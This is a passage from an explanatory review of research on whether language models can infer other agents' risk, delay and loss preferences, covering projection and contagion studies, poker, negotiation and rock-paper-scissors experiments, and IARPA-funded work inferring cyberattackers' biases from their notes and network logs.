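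Devaine and Daunizeau also estimated what each person assumed about the other before seeing any choices. People's own attitudes accounted for 38% of the variation in these starting assumptions for risk, 36% for delay and 29% for effort. People therefore project their own attitudes strongly onto others, at least at first. Forty informative choices are enough to overcome this, but a wargame excerpt may contain only a few.

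They argue that projection is a reasonable way to begin. If nobody knows exactly how cautious to be, one's own attitude to risk is evidence about what has worked, and other people have probably learned something similar. A starting guess also keeps the observer from reading too much into two or three noisy choices. The argument is weaker for an opponent, who may have trained under another doctrine and may be bluffing, whereas the programs in the experiment had no reason to mislead anyone.

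In *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences*, Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016) found an influence in the opposite direction, with people's own risk preferences shifting towards those of a peer whose choices they had watched. The 24 volunteers chose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble, watched the peer's choices, and predicted what the peer would do. According to Caltech, where the team worked, people learned the peer's preferences faster when these resembled their own. The peer was again a program, and the volunteers never saw how the gambles turned out, so they couldn't have learned that gambling paid.

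Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, showed people one player who gambled about a quarter of the time and another who gambled about three-quarters of the time. People's choices moved towards both players, but further towards the cautious one, and the result held in a replication with 61 new participants. A similar asymmetry may exist for choices about delayed rewards. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, patient examples changed people's choices in both non-autistic samples, while impulsive examples did so in only one.

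### Do models copy the people they read about?

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found something like contagion in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that both were worth the same but that people had preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of either currency and a guaranteed sum in one of them. The models took the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency people preferred, although this effect was smaller when taking the sum meant giving up half the expected winnings.

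In another version, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models still favoured Tenits, although the choice isn't evidence of liking Tenits more, since anyone who valued the currencies equally would make it too.

This is close to the mistake that a test of opponent modelling should detect. Choosing 12 over 11 is like assaulting a hill that is almost certain to fall, which a cautious commander would do as readily as a gambler. A model that treats every choice as evidence of a risk preference will call both risk-seeking. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih measured the models' own choices and didn't ask what they believed about the people. The models may therefore have misread the evidence or copied a word that kept appearing on the winning side.

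The models also copied biases even when the text identified them as biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models reports of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they became more loss-averse after reading reports of a stronger effect.

A model that has just read about a bold commander may become bolder itself, so its own preferences will seem to match its judgement of the commander. Researchers studying projection therefore need to measure the model's preferences in a separate conversation, before it has seen any opponent.

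### What do models themselves prefer?

Language models have mostly been cautious in recent tests of their own risk preferences, with exceptions on some tasks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by the average return and how much it varied. One option might offer 5% with little variation and another 12% with twice as much. Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees.

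The models ranked investments consistently and turned down options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that nobody should want. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter answer, so their results may not hold for a model that reasons before answering.

Results vary more in poker. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seated six copies of the same model at a table and counted how often they entered a hand. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23%. When the six different models played each other, most kept their style, but GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

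Entering many hands, which Rong and colleagues treat as a sign of risk-seeking, could also be good play against opponents who fold too easily. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and Gemini won 8%, though winning more hands doesn't prove that a player wins more money. Measuring the models' own risk-seeking therefore involves the same ambiguity between preference, belief and skill as the wargame questions.

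*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* avoids part of this problem by asking a model how dangerous a situation is before asking what it would do. Six models flew a simulated drone, assessed patients and invested money. Five kept almost the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest of the six with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. A model like that has no single risk preference to project onto an opponent.

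Findings on how patient models are contradict each other. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave models a choice between a sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. All the models that understood the task well enough to be analysed were more impatient than people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites other early studies with the same result.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found instead that the models were more patient than people typically are. They used the formula A / (1 + kd), which gives the present value of an amount A that arrives after d days. A higher k means more impatience. People typically have a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 to them now. The models had a k below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least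 $87.

Newer models may be more patient, but the studies also used different sums, delays and questions. Even within one study the preference was unstable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small version of Qwen3 $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. The model picked the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of that option's position in the list. The strongest commercial models almost always avoided this mistake.

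### Does projection fit the wargame scores?

No published study appears to have measured a model's own risk or time preferences and then checked whether they predict its mistakes about others. *People will agree what I think* (2024) provides the nearest evidence, though it is more general. It adapted a psychological experiment on false consensus and found the effect in language models. The effect was strongest when the prompt gave supporting information and asked for no reasoning, and weakest when it gave opposing information and had the model reason in several steps.

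The wargame scores allow a crude check. Nobody has published the risk and time preferences of the exact versions of R1, Qwen3 and V3 in the benchmark, but the 2026 studies would suggest that all three are patient and cautious. If so, and if they project those preferences onto their opponents, they should do better on long-term than on short-term opponents, and better on risk-averse than on risk-seeking ones. Every number in this table should then be positive.

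| Difference in score, in points | R1 | Qwen3 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: long-term minus short-term | +38.8 | +9.9 | +38.1 |
| Prediction: long-term minus short-term | +12.3 | +18.8 | +12.3 |
| Attribution: risk-averse minus risk-seeking | −11.5 | +8.9 | +20.0 |
| Prediction: risk-averse minus risk-seeking | −9.2 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

Projected patience fits all six comparisons, while projected caution fits only two, though several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. A preference for the label "long-term" can't directly explain the prediction results for reward, because the options there are actions. A model would get these scores if it picked whatever it would do itself and its own play was patient. It would also get them if it had mostly read about sensible long-term plans, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

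Another possible explanation for the risk scores is that models overestimate how rationally people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by GPT-4o and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. If an assault earns 50 points on average and holding earns 40, such a model would predict that any competent player attacks, so it would be slow to call the attacker a gambler. A cautious model that projected its caution might be slow to do so too. People make a similar assumption when they interpret each other's choices, so comparing models with people might not reveal the mistake.

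If models assume rationality, bold and cautious models should make the same mistakes about the same opponents, whereas if they project their own attitude to risk, their mistakes should vary with that attitude. A comparison of existing models would be hard to interpret because they differ in so many other ways. But Buchanan and Foster trained a single open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, so researchers could use their method to make a bold copy and a cautious copy, and show both the same opponents.

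Rios-Sialer and colleagues have a comparable method for patience. They altered a model's internal activity as it ran, which made the odds of it favouring a long-term option over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. This method would give a less clean test, because the alteration might make the model more inclined to write the words "long-term" about anyone. Asking the model to choose between unlabelled actions would help rule that out.

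## Can models recover preferences when the right answer is known?

Nobody outside the project can check the labels in the wargame benchmark. Experimenters avoid this problem by programming the opponent themselves, so they know its preferences or strategy. In studies of this kind, models often recover an opponent's priorities about as well as a simple counting rule. The models agree much less about which opponents are risk-seeking.

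### Priorities in a negotiation

The preferences are easiest to define in bargaining over several issues at once. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave each negotiator a hidden weight W for every issue and a hidden score V, between 0 and 1, for every option. An offer o is worth

U(o) = Σ Wᵢ · Vᵢ(o),

where the weights add up to 1.

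Suppose two people are planning a holiday. One of them gives accommodation a weight of 0.7 and the destination 0.3. She scores a hotel at 1, a hostel at 0.2, Paris at 1 and Berlin at 0.6. A hotel in Berlin is worth 0.88 to her, and a hostel in Paris only 0.44. As the deadline approaches, she will give up Paris before she gives up the hotel, and an observer who sees this can infer that she cares more about accommodation.

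The negotiators in the study were four conventional programs with different tactics for making concessions. They held 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds each, in five scenarios. Eight language models read one side's offers and the time left when each was made, then estimated all of that side's weights and scores. The instructions said that early offers show what the opponent really wants, and that the issues on which it rarely changes its position matter most to it.

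Two older methods, Frequentist and Scientist, use similar assumptions without a language model. Frequentist adds 1 − t to an issue's score whenever the opponent repeats its choice on that issue in consecutive offers. Here t is the fraction of the time that has passed, so early repetition counts for more. It scores each option by how often the opponent asks for it. Scientist compares blocks of offers instead of single ones and raises an issue's score only if the opponent has also made a concession, which makes it less sensitive to stray offers.

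Kuru and colleagues ranked every possible deal once by its estimated value and once by its true value, then used rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Scenario | Best language model | Better counting method |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.71 (Frequentist) |
| Holiday | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.76 (Frequentist) |
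| Fruit | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.83 (Scientist) |
| Energy | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.76 (Scientist) |
| Island | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.90 (Frequentist) |

The table favours the models, because for each scenario it shows the best of eight models but the better of only two counting methods, both chosen after the results were known. Averaged over the five scenarios, Frequentist scores 0.78 and the best language model, o4-mini, scores 0.76. These averages don't support Kuru and colleagues' conclusion that the models generally outperformed the older methods. The models' scores also varied more. In the Island scenario, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.60 with a spread of 0.29, compared with 0.90 and 0.05 for Frequentist.

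The evidence for the models is stronger when they estimate how much each deal is worth. In four of the five scenarios, the best model's estimates were closer to the true values than those of either counting method. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

This task doesn't involve risk, and nobody asked the models about patience, although the offers probably contained some evidence of it. A negotiator who concedes early on the destination may be impatient, or may just not care where the holiday is.

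The traveller in the flight-booking task described earlier, on which Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate an ideal observer, also has hidden priorities. But the traveller is a customer and gains nothing by choosing a bad flight to hide a dislike of early departures. A negotiator can benefit from pretending to care about the hotel, because she can later give it up in return for something she really wants. The four programs in the negotiation study had no such tactic.

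### Learning to guess an opponent's type

Nobody can build an ideal observer for most real games, so researchers can't train models on its guesses in those games. *EpiAgent* (2026), partly from the institute behind the wargame benchmark, describes a training method that needs neither an ideal observer nor the right answers. It rewards a guess about the opponent if the guess helps predict what the opponent does next.

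The researchers used a small language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, in two games. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from a classified advertisement for up to ten turns. Each has a target price, a walk-away price and one of three types:

- A patient player makes small, slow concessions and will walk away from a poor price.
- A balanced player concedes gradually and expects the same in return.
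- An urgent player makes large, quick concessions to be sure of a deal.

These types resemble reward orientation because the patient player delays agreement in the hope of a larger gain. However, an urgent player may also be cautious and fear that the deal will collapse.

The other game is Kuhn poker, which has three cards and bets of one chip. The researchers extended it to five rounds to give players time to reveal their habits. The balanced type mixes its play to stay unpredictable, the aggressive type often bluffs with weak cards, and the conservative type folds to most bets. The fourth type, the "calling station", hardly ever folds because it thinks that others are bluffing. It is a useful case for opponent modelling because this belief, rather than a liking for risk, leads it to take many risks.

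The researchers set each player's type by describing it in the player's instructions. The observer knew the list of types but not which one it faced, so guessing would be right 33% of the time in bargaining and 25% in poker.

During training, the same model plays both sides. At each turn it goes through four steps:

1. It reads the history of the game and guesses the opponent's type. In bargaining it also guesses the opponent's two prices.
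2. It chooses an action in the light of that guess.
3. The opponent replies.
4. The program calculates how likely the model would have thought that reply if the guess were right.

The reward for the guess is the logarithm of that probability, adjusted for the length of the reply:

reward = log p(reply | history, own action, guess).

For example, suppose a buyer offers $50 for a $100 bicycle, and the seller comes down only to $95. That reply is more likely from a patient seller than an urgent one, so the guess "patient" scores higher. This is close to the Bayesian calculation in the hill example, which also favours whichever explanation makes the observed moves most likely. Training alternates between ten updates to improve the guesses and ten to improve the actions, for about 120 updates in all.

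The model got better at naming the opponent's type in both games, by the halfway point and again by the end, although the training never used the true types. To test whether the guesses affected play, the researchers replaced them with either a random type or the true one. The bargaining score is 0 for a deal at the player's walk-away price and 1 for a deal at its target. In poker, a player gets 1 for finishing ahead and −1 for finishing behind.

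| Role | Random type | Model's own guess | True type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, acting first | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Poker, acting second | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |

In three of the four roles, the model's own guesses gave between 72% and 80% of the benefit of knowing the opponent's true type. In the seller role, they gave only 23%. These percentages are rough, especially in poker, where the scores for the model's own guesses have standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09. Still, they suggest that the guesses contained real information about the opponent.

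The model predicts replies from a copy of itself, or in the tests from another version of the same small model, so it starts with a good idea of how its opponents behave. The method would lose this advantage against people. In bargaining, the model might also learn to recognise an urgent seller from eager wording instead of the prices.

The opponents may not have acted out their types reliably either. The accuracy tests used an untrained version of the model as the opponent. In a wider set of poker games, that version made an invalid move in 22.5% of the games in which it acted second. A model that has trouble following the rules may also have trouble playing conservatively for five rounds.

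### Risk tolerance at the poker table

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly about risk. They seated six models at tables of Texas Hold'em poker with five programmed players whose strategies never changed. Two were "tight" and played few hands, and two were "loose" and played many. Each pair had one passive player, which mostly called, and one aggressive player, which often raised. The fifth, the "maniac", bet heavily with almost any hand.

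The models didn't know which players were programs. After each hand, they rated every opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, how often it bluffed, how readily it called and how often it stayed in until the cards were shown. The system limited each rating change to 0.05 per hand.

The models' instructions included a summary of each opponent's long-run statistics and hints about two of the traits, so the models didn't have to infer these traits from the raw play. According to one hint, a player who calls much more than it raises should get a high rating for readiness to call. The instructions gave no hint or definition for risk tolerance or aggressiveness, so each model had to rely on its own interpretation of those terms.

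All six models soon ranked the programs in much the same order for aggressiveness, and their rankings matched how the programs played. Their rankings for risk tolerance diverged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models differed in what they counted as risk. The appendix supports this by listing the playing statistic that each model's ratings followed most closely. In the table, a negative correlation with folding means that the model gave higher ratings to players who folded less.

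| Model | Statistic closest to its risk-tolerance ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | How often the player folds | −0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | How often the player folds | −0.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | How often the player folds | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | How often the player raises | 0.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Share of hands the player enters | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Share of hands the player enters | 0.9 |

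The loose-passive program puts money into many pots but seldom raises. A model that infers risk tolerance from the share of hands entered will classify it as risk-tolerant, while one that looks at raises will classify it as cautious. Neither is wrong, because the program has no attitude to risk. It follows rules about hand strength and pot size, and nobody gave it a utility function that a model could recover.

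The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. They compare rankings of only five players, and two random rankings of five would have a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues also picked the closest of several statistics for each model, which makes a high correlation by chance even more likely.

### Did changing the risk rating change the play?

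Wang and colleagues then tested whether the models used the ratings. They took decisions the models had already made, changed one rating of the opponents, kept the rest of the instructions the same, and had the models decide again. The change multiplied or divided the odds p/(1 − p) by about 12, so a rating of 0.50 became 0.92 or 0.08.

Changing the risk-tolerance rating altered 27% of decisions on average, but some of these might have changed anyway, because a language model can decide differently when rerun with the same ratings. Wang and colleagues measured this for aggressiveness. When they reran decisions with the original ratings, 24.6% changed, compared with 25.3% when they altered the aggressiveness ratings. Altering the ratings therefore added 0.7 percentage points.

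They report no such check for risk tolerance. The reruns from the aggressiveness experiment provide a rough substitute.

| Model | Decisions that changed with an altered risk rating | Decisions that changed with nothing altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28% | 23% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 28% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40% | 29% |
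| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 27% |

Only Llama-4-Maverick stands out clearly. For most of the others, random variation could account for nearly all the changes.

Wang and colleagues argue that it can't, because 88% of decisions were consistent with the direction they expected. They give no formula for this figure, but it may count decisions that stayed the same as consistent. If so, those decisions account for 73 of the 88 percentage points. The other 15 would come from the 27% of decisions that changed, so only a little over half of the changes would have gone in the expected direction. The figures for individual models fit this reading. Llama changed the most decisions and has the lowest consistency, about 80%, while Gemini changed the fewest and has the highest, about 94%.

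If a model used the rating, raising it and lowering it should have opposite effects, but Gemini, Llama and Qwen folded less often in both cases. Llama folded 3.8 percentage points less often when its opponents seemed more risk-tolerant and 4.2 points less often when they seemed more cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that these models acted on their estimates of an opponent's attitude to risk.

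### Recovering a whole strategy

The programs at the poker table had definite rules of play that a model could try to recover. In their code-writing test, Rahmani and colleagues asked models to do this and compared two ways of gathering evidence. In the passive version, the model saw 20 new games in each of five rounds, against opponents it hadn't chosen. In the active version, it could also write up to five opponents of its own per round to see how the target program reacted to them.

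The score is the average distance between the moves of the model's program and those of the target in the same situations. It runs from 0, for identical moves, to 1. Near misses raise the score less than large ones, so in poker, betting 90 chips when the target bets 100 raises it much less than folding does. Programs picked at random from the pool scored 0.35.

| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
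|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement over a random program came from watching alone. Probing helped DeepSeek v4 Pro considerably and GPT-5 slightly, but on average it made almost no difference to the other two. The quality of the probes seems to have mattered. In BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and other snakes, so that games would last longer and put the target in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing, and in BattleSnake it did worse with probes (a distance of 0.32) than without them (0.21).

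Replacing the raw record of play with a written summary also hurt GPT-5.4-mini, whose average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, but GPT-5 got only slightly worse. Summaries helped in one game, Halite, but elsewhere they usually left out useful detail about how the target acted in particular situations. The poker profiles in *TriEx* relied on such summaries. A player's overall folding rate, for example, doesn't show whether it folds good hands to large bets, which would be better evidence of caution than folding bad ones.

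In poker, GPT-5 got within 0.05 of the target's play just by watching, but that reveals little about risk preference. If the target folds middling hands to large raises, the code shows that rule but not whether its author disliked large swings or underestimated such hands. Even the recovered rule may differ from the original, because Rahmani and colleagues point out that different programs can behave almost identically over a limited number of games.

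### Naming a strategy from a list

A model can also identify a strategy by choosing it from a list instead of writing a program. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, showed three models a 200-round match of rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly asked them which of 19 listed strategies each player was using. Most of the strategies were fixed proportions, such as playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Three were rules for reacting to the previous round. The models could look back over at most 50 rounds, and they had to name both players' strategies correctly to score. Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

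| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mostly paper against half paper, half scissors | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed proportions against a player who reacts | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o3 did better in the first match than its score of 57.5% suggests. Two other strategies on the list also play rock half the time and use both other moves, so they differ from the right answer only in how they divide the rest between paper and scissors. In 50 rounds, luck often makes one look like another. An ideal observer who saw only the last 50 rounds and started with no favourite would name the rock-heavy player correctly about 53% of the time, so o3's score, which comes from a single match, was probably close to the best achievable. In the second match, the ideal observer would be right roughly 70% of the time, and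 o3 fell further short of that.

The third match is harder to judge because Wang and Liu describe the player with fixed proportions in two ways. In their chart of outcomes, it chooses all three moves equally often, but in their text it has the same proportions as the mostly-paper player in the second match. If the text is right, no observer could tell which of the two players it is.

The other player in that match always countered its opponent's tendency from the round before, which should have been easy to spot by comparing each move with the previous round. The models mainly counted how often each move appeared, and they scored close to zero, whereas o3 had done well when counting was enough. This weakness would also matter in a wargame, where an attack means little apart from the situation red faced.

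### What planted traits cannot show

Programmed players are much more consistent than people. The maniac plays every hand by the same rules, whereas people can get tired, lose their tempers or decide they have been too reckless. Erratic play considerably weakens the evidence about a player's preferences, as the hill example showed. A model that infers programmed players' preferences well may therefore do much worse with people.

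The target programs in Rahmani and colleagues' test also never changed their play to mislead a model that was probing them. Human opponents can do that, and the observer doesn't get a list of the three or four types they might be. A real seller could be patient about the price, urgent about the delivery date and inconsistent about both.

A planted trait may not be the one its name suggests. Suppose a poker player can fold and keep 40 chips, or call and have a 35% chance of ending up with 100 and otherwise nothing. Calling is worth 35 chips on average, so a risk-neutral player who knows the odds folds. The gambling type from the hill example, who values points by their square, values the call as much as a certain 59 chips and therefore calls. A risk-neutral player who wrongly puts the chance at 55% also calls. If both keep making such calls, they enter the same number of pots and fold equally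 often, so a model given only those statistics must rate their risk tolerance the same.

If the odds were public, the two players could be told apart, as in the hill example, because only the gambler would keep calling. An observer who can distinguish them knows something about risk preference that betting frequency alone doesn't reveal. None of these studies includes such a pair of players.

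## Can models infer the risk attitudes of real attackers?

Recognising a human hacker's attitude to risk is closer to what a defender needs than recognising a poker program. But no experimenter programmed the hacker's attitude, so nobody knows the right answer in advance, and researchers have to look for it outside the attack itself. Those in a US programme called ReSCIND have mostly used questionnaires.

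IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched ReSCIND in February 2024, according to *IARPA Kicks Off Cybersecurity Research Focused on Attackers' Psychology* (2024), a government press release. IARPA wants to identify the biases that affect attackers, learn to influence their behaviour, and build defences that adapt to it automatically. *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense*, by Charles River Analytics, describes one such defence, which threatens the gains an intruder has already made so that the intruder protects them instead of going further.

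Most of the programme's work with language models comes from a project called GAMBiT. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of experiments with 61 skilled participants, who each spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a small business's simulated network and steal data.

### Loss aversion, ambiguity aversion and risk preference

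Loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, is easy to mistake for risk aversion. Suppose a person counts every lost point double and can take a bet with an even chance of winning 100 points or losing 60. On average the bet gains 20 points, but to this person it is worth

0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 2 · 60 = −10,

so they refuse. The same person might still choose the assault on the hill over a certain 40 points, because a failed assault takes away nothing they already have. An observer who saw only the refused bet would call them risk-averse.

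Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a classic puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Their beliefs about the mixture can't explain this, because red and black can't both make up less than half of the second urn. A person can avoid unknown odds and still enjoy gambling when the odds are known.

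Carney and colleagues give an example of each attitude. A risk-averse attacker prefers a method that works 90% of the time to one that works half the time but gains much more when it succeeds. A loss-averse attacker avoids an effective but noisy method because they could lose the access they already have. An ambiguity-averse attacker would rather target well-documented software than a company's in-house application.

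Researchers in the programme don't all make these distinctions in the same way. IARPA (2025) describes a survey in which another team treated ambiguity aversion as one of five variations of loss aversion.

### Counting the ways an attacker keeps access

The central study is *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). During the two-day exercise, participants wrote timestamped notes about what they were doing and why. GPT-4o split the notes into separate actions and labelled whether each one was a "persistence technique", a way of keeping access to a system after breaking in. It chose from the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and wrote an explanation before each label so that the researchers could check it. The paper doesn't report how often the labels were right.

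Notes from 17 people were usable. GPT-4o found between 6 and 27 persistence techniques per person, with an average of about 14. The most common were changes to how a system checks logins, changes to accounts, and the use of real accounts. An attacker may also use a real account just to get in, so the purpose isn't always clear.

Hans and colleagues treated the number of persistence techniques as a sign of loss aversion, on the theory that someone who hates losing access will work harder to keep it. They compared this number with three questionnaire scores. The General Risk Propensity Scale asks people how far they agree with statements such as "Taking risks makes life more fun". The other two measure how well people resist being swayed by whether the same problem is framed as a gain or a loss.

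The table shows how each score was related to the number of techniques, first on its own and then in a regression that estimates each score's effect while holding the others constant.

| Questionnaire score | Correlation | p-value | Regression: change in techniques per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General risk propensity | −0.43 | 0.065 | −4.4 | 0.045 |
| Resistance to gain framing | −0.09 | 0.70 | +3.9 | 0.12 |
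| Resistance to loss framing | −0.20 | 0.41 | −2.5 | 0.29 |

People who described themselves as less inclined to take risks tended to use more persistence techniques. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 6.5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Risk propensity is significant in the regression, but the regression as a whole is not (p = 0.133). The regression explains 38% of the variation in the number of techniques, or 20% after adjusting for the use of four predictors on so few people.

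The reported p-value of 0.065 doesn't match the stated sample of 17 people. A correlation of −0.43 gives a p-value of about 0.084 with 17 people and 0.065 with 19. The confidence interval and regression figures also imply 19 people, but the average number of techniques and the percentages for each technique fit 17. Beltz and colleagues report that 19 people completed one round of the exercise, so the tests may include two people whose notes Hans and colleagues otherwise left out. In a group this small, two people could noticeably change the result.

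Even a true correlation of −0.43 would predict an individual attacker's risk propensity poorly. If both measures followed a bell curve, the number of techniques would correctly predict whether an attacker was in the upper or lower half of the group for risk propensity about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What did the model infer?

GPT-4o only labelled actions. Hans and colleagues supplied the theory that keeping access is a sign of loss aversion, and they did the counting and comparison themselves. The model never estimated anyone's attitude to risk or loss, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that it could.

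The results are also better evidence about risk propensity than about loss aversion. Hans and colleagues had no direct measure of loss aversion, so they call the questionnaires "conceptual surrogates". The framing scores are closer to loss aversion in theory, since they concern how people react to gains and losses, but they were almost unrelated to the number of techniques.

Keeping access may simply be good practice. A professional with two days to reach a distant target has good reason to protect the access gained on the first morning, even if losing it would not upset them. In the regression, participants in the less experienced division used about 4.8 fewer techniques than the experts. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.109), but it is consistent with persistence being partly a skill.

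Another ReSCIND team tested a related idea, the endowment effect, in which people often overvalue something just because they own it. Psychologists often attribute this to loss aversion. Fry reports in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that the team gave some attackers login details for a protected machine to make them feel that it was theirs. Nearly everyone kept attacking the machine they were on, whether or not they had received the details. If attackers stay on a machine anyway, their staying can't show who is especially attached to their access.

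Beltz and colleagues even treat persistence, meaning setting up a way to keep access, as evidence against loss aversion. Their program estimates an attacker's biases from labelled actions, on the assumption that loss-averse attackers avoid anything likely to get them discovered. Persistence makes discovery more likely.

A trap in the same project adds a third interpretation. A planted file offered a login that might work at once and mentioned a slower but more reliable way in. Beltz and colleagues treated using the login immediately as a sign of loss aversion, because the slower route would feel like a loss of time. But an attacker can also lose access or secrecy, and protecting one of the three often puts another at risk. Unless researchers know which loss an attacker cares about most, they can explain almost any choice as loss aversion.

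The project also measured risk preference more directly, rating attackers as more risk-tolerant if they used noisy tools early and quickly tried to gain more powerful accounts. But an attacker may use noisy tools because they don't know anyone is monitoring them, so this measure can confuse preference with belief. Beltz and colleagues developed it late in the project and report no test of its accuracy.

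### Estimating ambiguity aversion

Carney and colleagues' December 2025 study of ambiguity aversion used notes and network logs from the GAMBiT exercises, which a language model again turned into labelled actions. A separate program then estimated the probability that each action reflected ambiguity aversion. It raised its estimate when the attacker chose a familiar option over an uncertain one that might have gained more. It calculated an option's uncertainty from how new and complex the option was and how much its success had varied before.

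The program produced 1,583 estimates for 29 people, which Carney and colleagues compared with the estimates of the project's loss-aversion program.

| | Ambiguity aversion | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Estimates above 0.5 | 15% | 0% |

Carney and colleagues' conclusion that loss aversion explains more of the attackers' behaviour doesn't follow from its higher average estimate. The loss-aversion estimates barely varied, so they may be of little use for telling which attackers were more loss-averse. Carney and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss-aversion program mainly measures risk aversion. They describe the ambiguity program as more decisive because more of its estimates were above 0.5, but a confident estimate can still be wrong.

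Carney and colleagues didn't check either set of estimates against an independent measure of the trait. The participants had filled in questionnaires about risk, framing and reflective thinking, but none about ambiguity. They call their settings exploratory and say a real test would require a defence that acts on the estimates and changes what attackers do.

They also point out that participants faced no serious penalty for getting caught. A criminal who breaks into a company risks prison, whereas these professionals had permission and risked little more than wasted time. Someone who is bold in such an exercise may be very careful in a real one, so even accurate estimates might not apply to real attacks.

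### Notes and logs

Notes are much easier to interpret than logs because they can state reasons. Suppose two attackers each create a spare account. One writes "in case they lock me out" and the other writes "the client wants to know if we can stay in". The first note suggests worry about losing access, while the second attacker is just following instructions. In the logs, the two actions could look identical. (Notes aren't a perfect record of motives either, since people leave things out and may explain a lucky guess as a plan.)

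Defenders can't read an intruder's notes, so a practical system would have to work from logs. Hans, Marsella and colleagues tested part of this approach in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (October 2025). Their logs came from Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic and raises alerts. Encryption hid the contents of the traffic, but the logs still showed details such as when each connection happened and how much data it carried. A language model grouped the log entries into actions, then matched each action to the ATT&CK catalogue.

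Hans and colleagues compared the log-based system's results with labels that a language model had given to the attackers' notes. The types of activity that the system detected usually appeared in the notes too, but it missed much of what the notes contained. It found more than 90% of the early activity visible from outside, such as network scanning, but did much worse on activity inside a machine, including persistence. The comparison shows how far two automated readings agree, and both could contain the same mistakes.

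The paper discusses loss aversion and risk tolerance but reports no score for any trait and no comparison with the questionnaires. The authors leave trait inference to later work.

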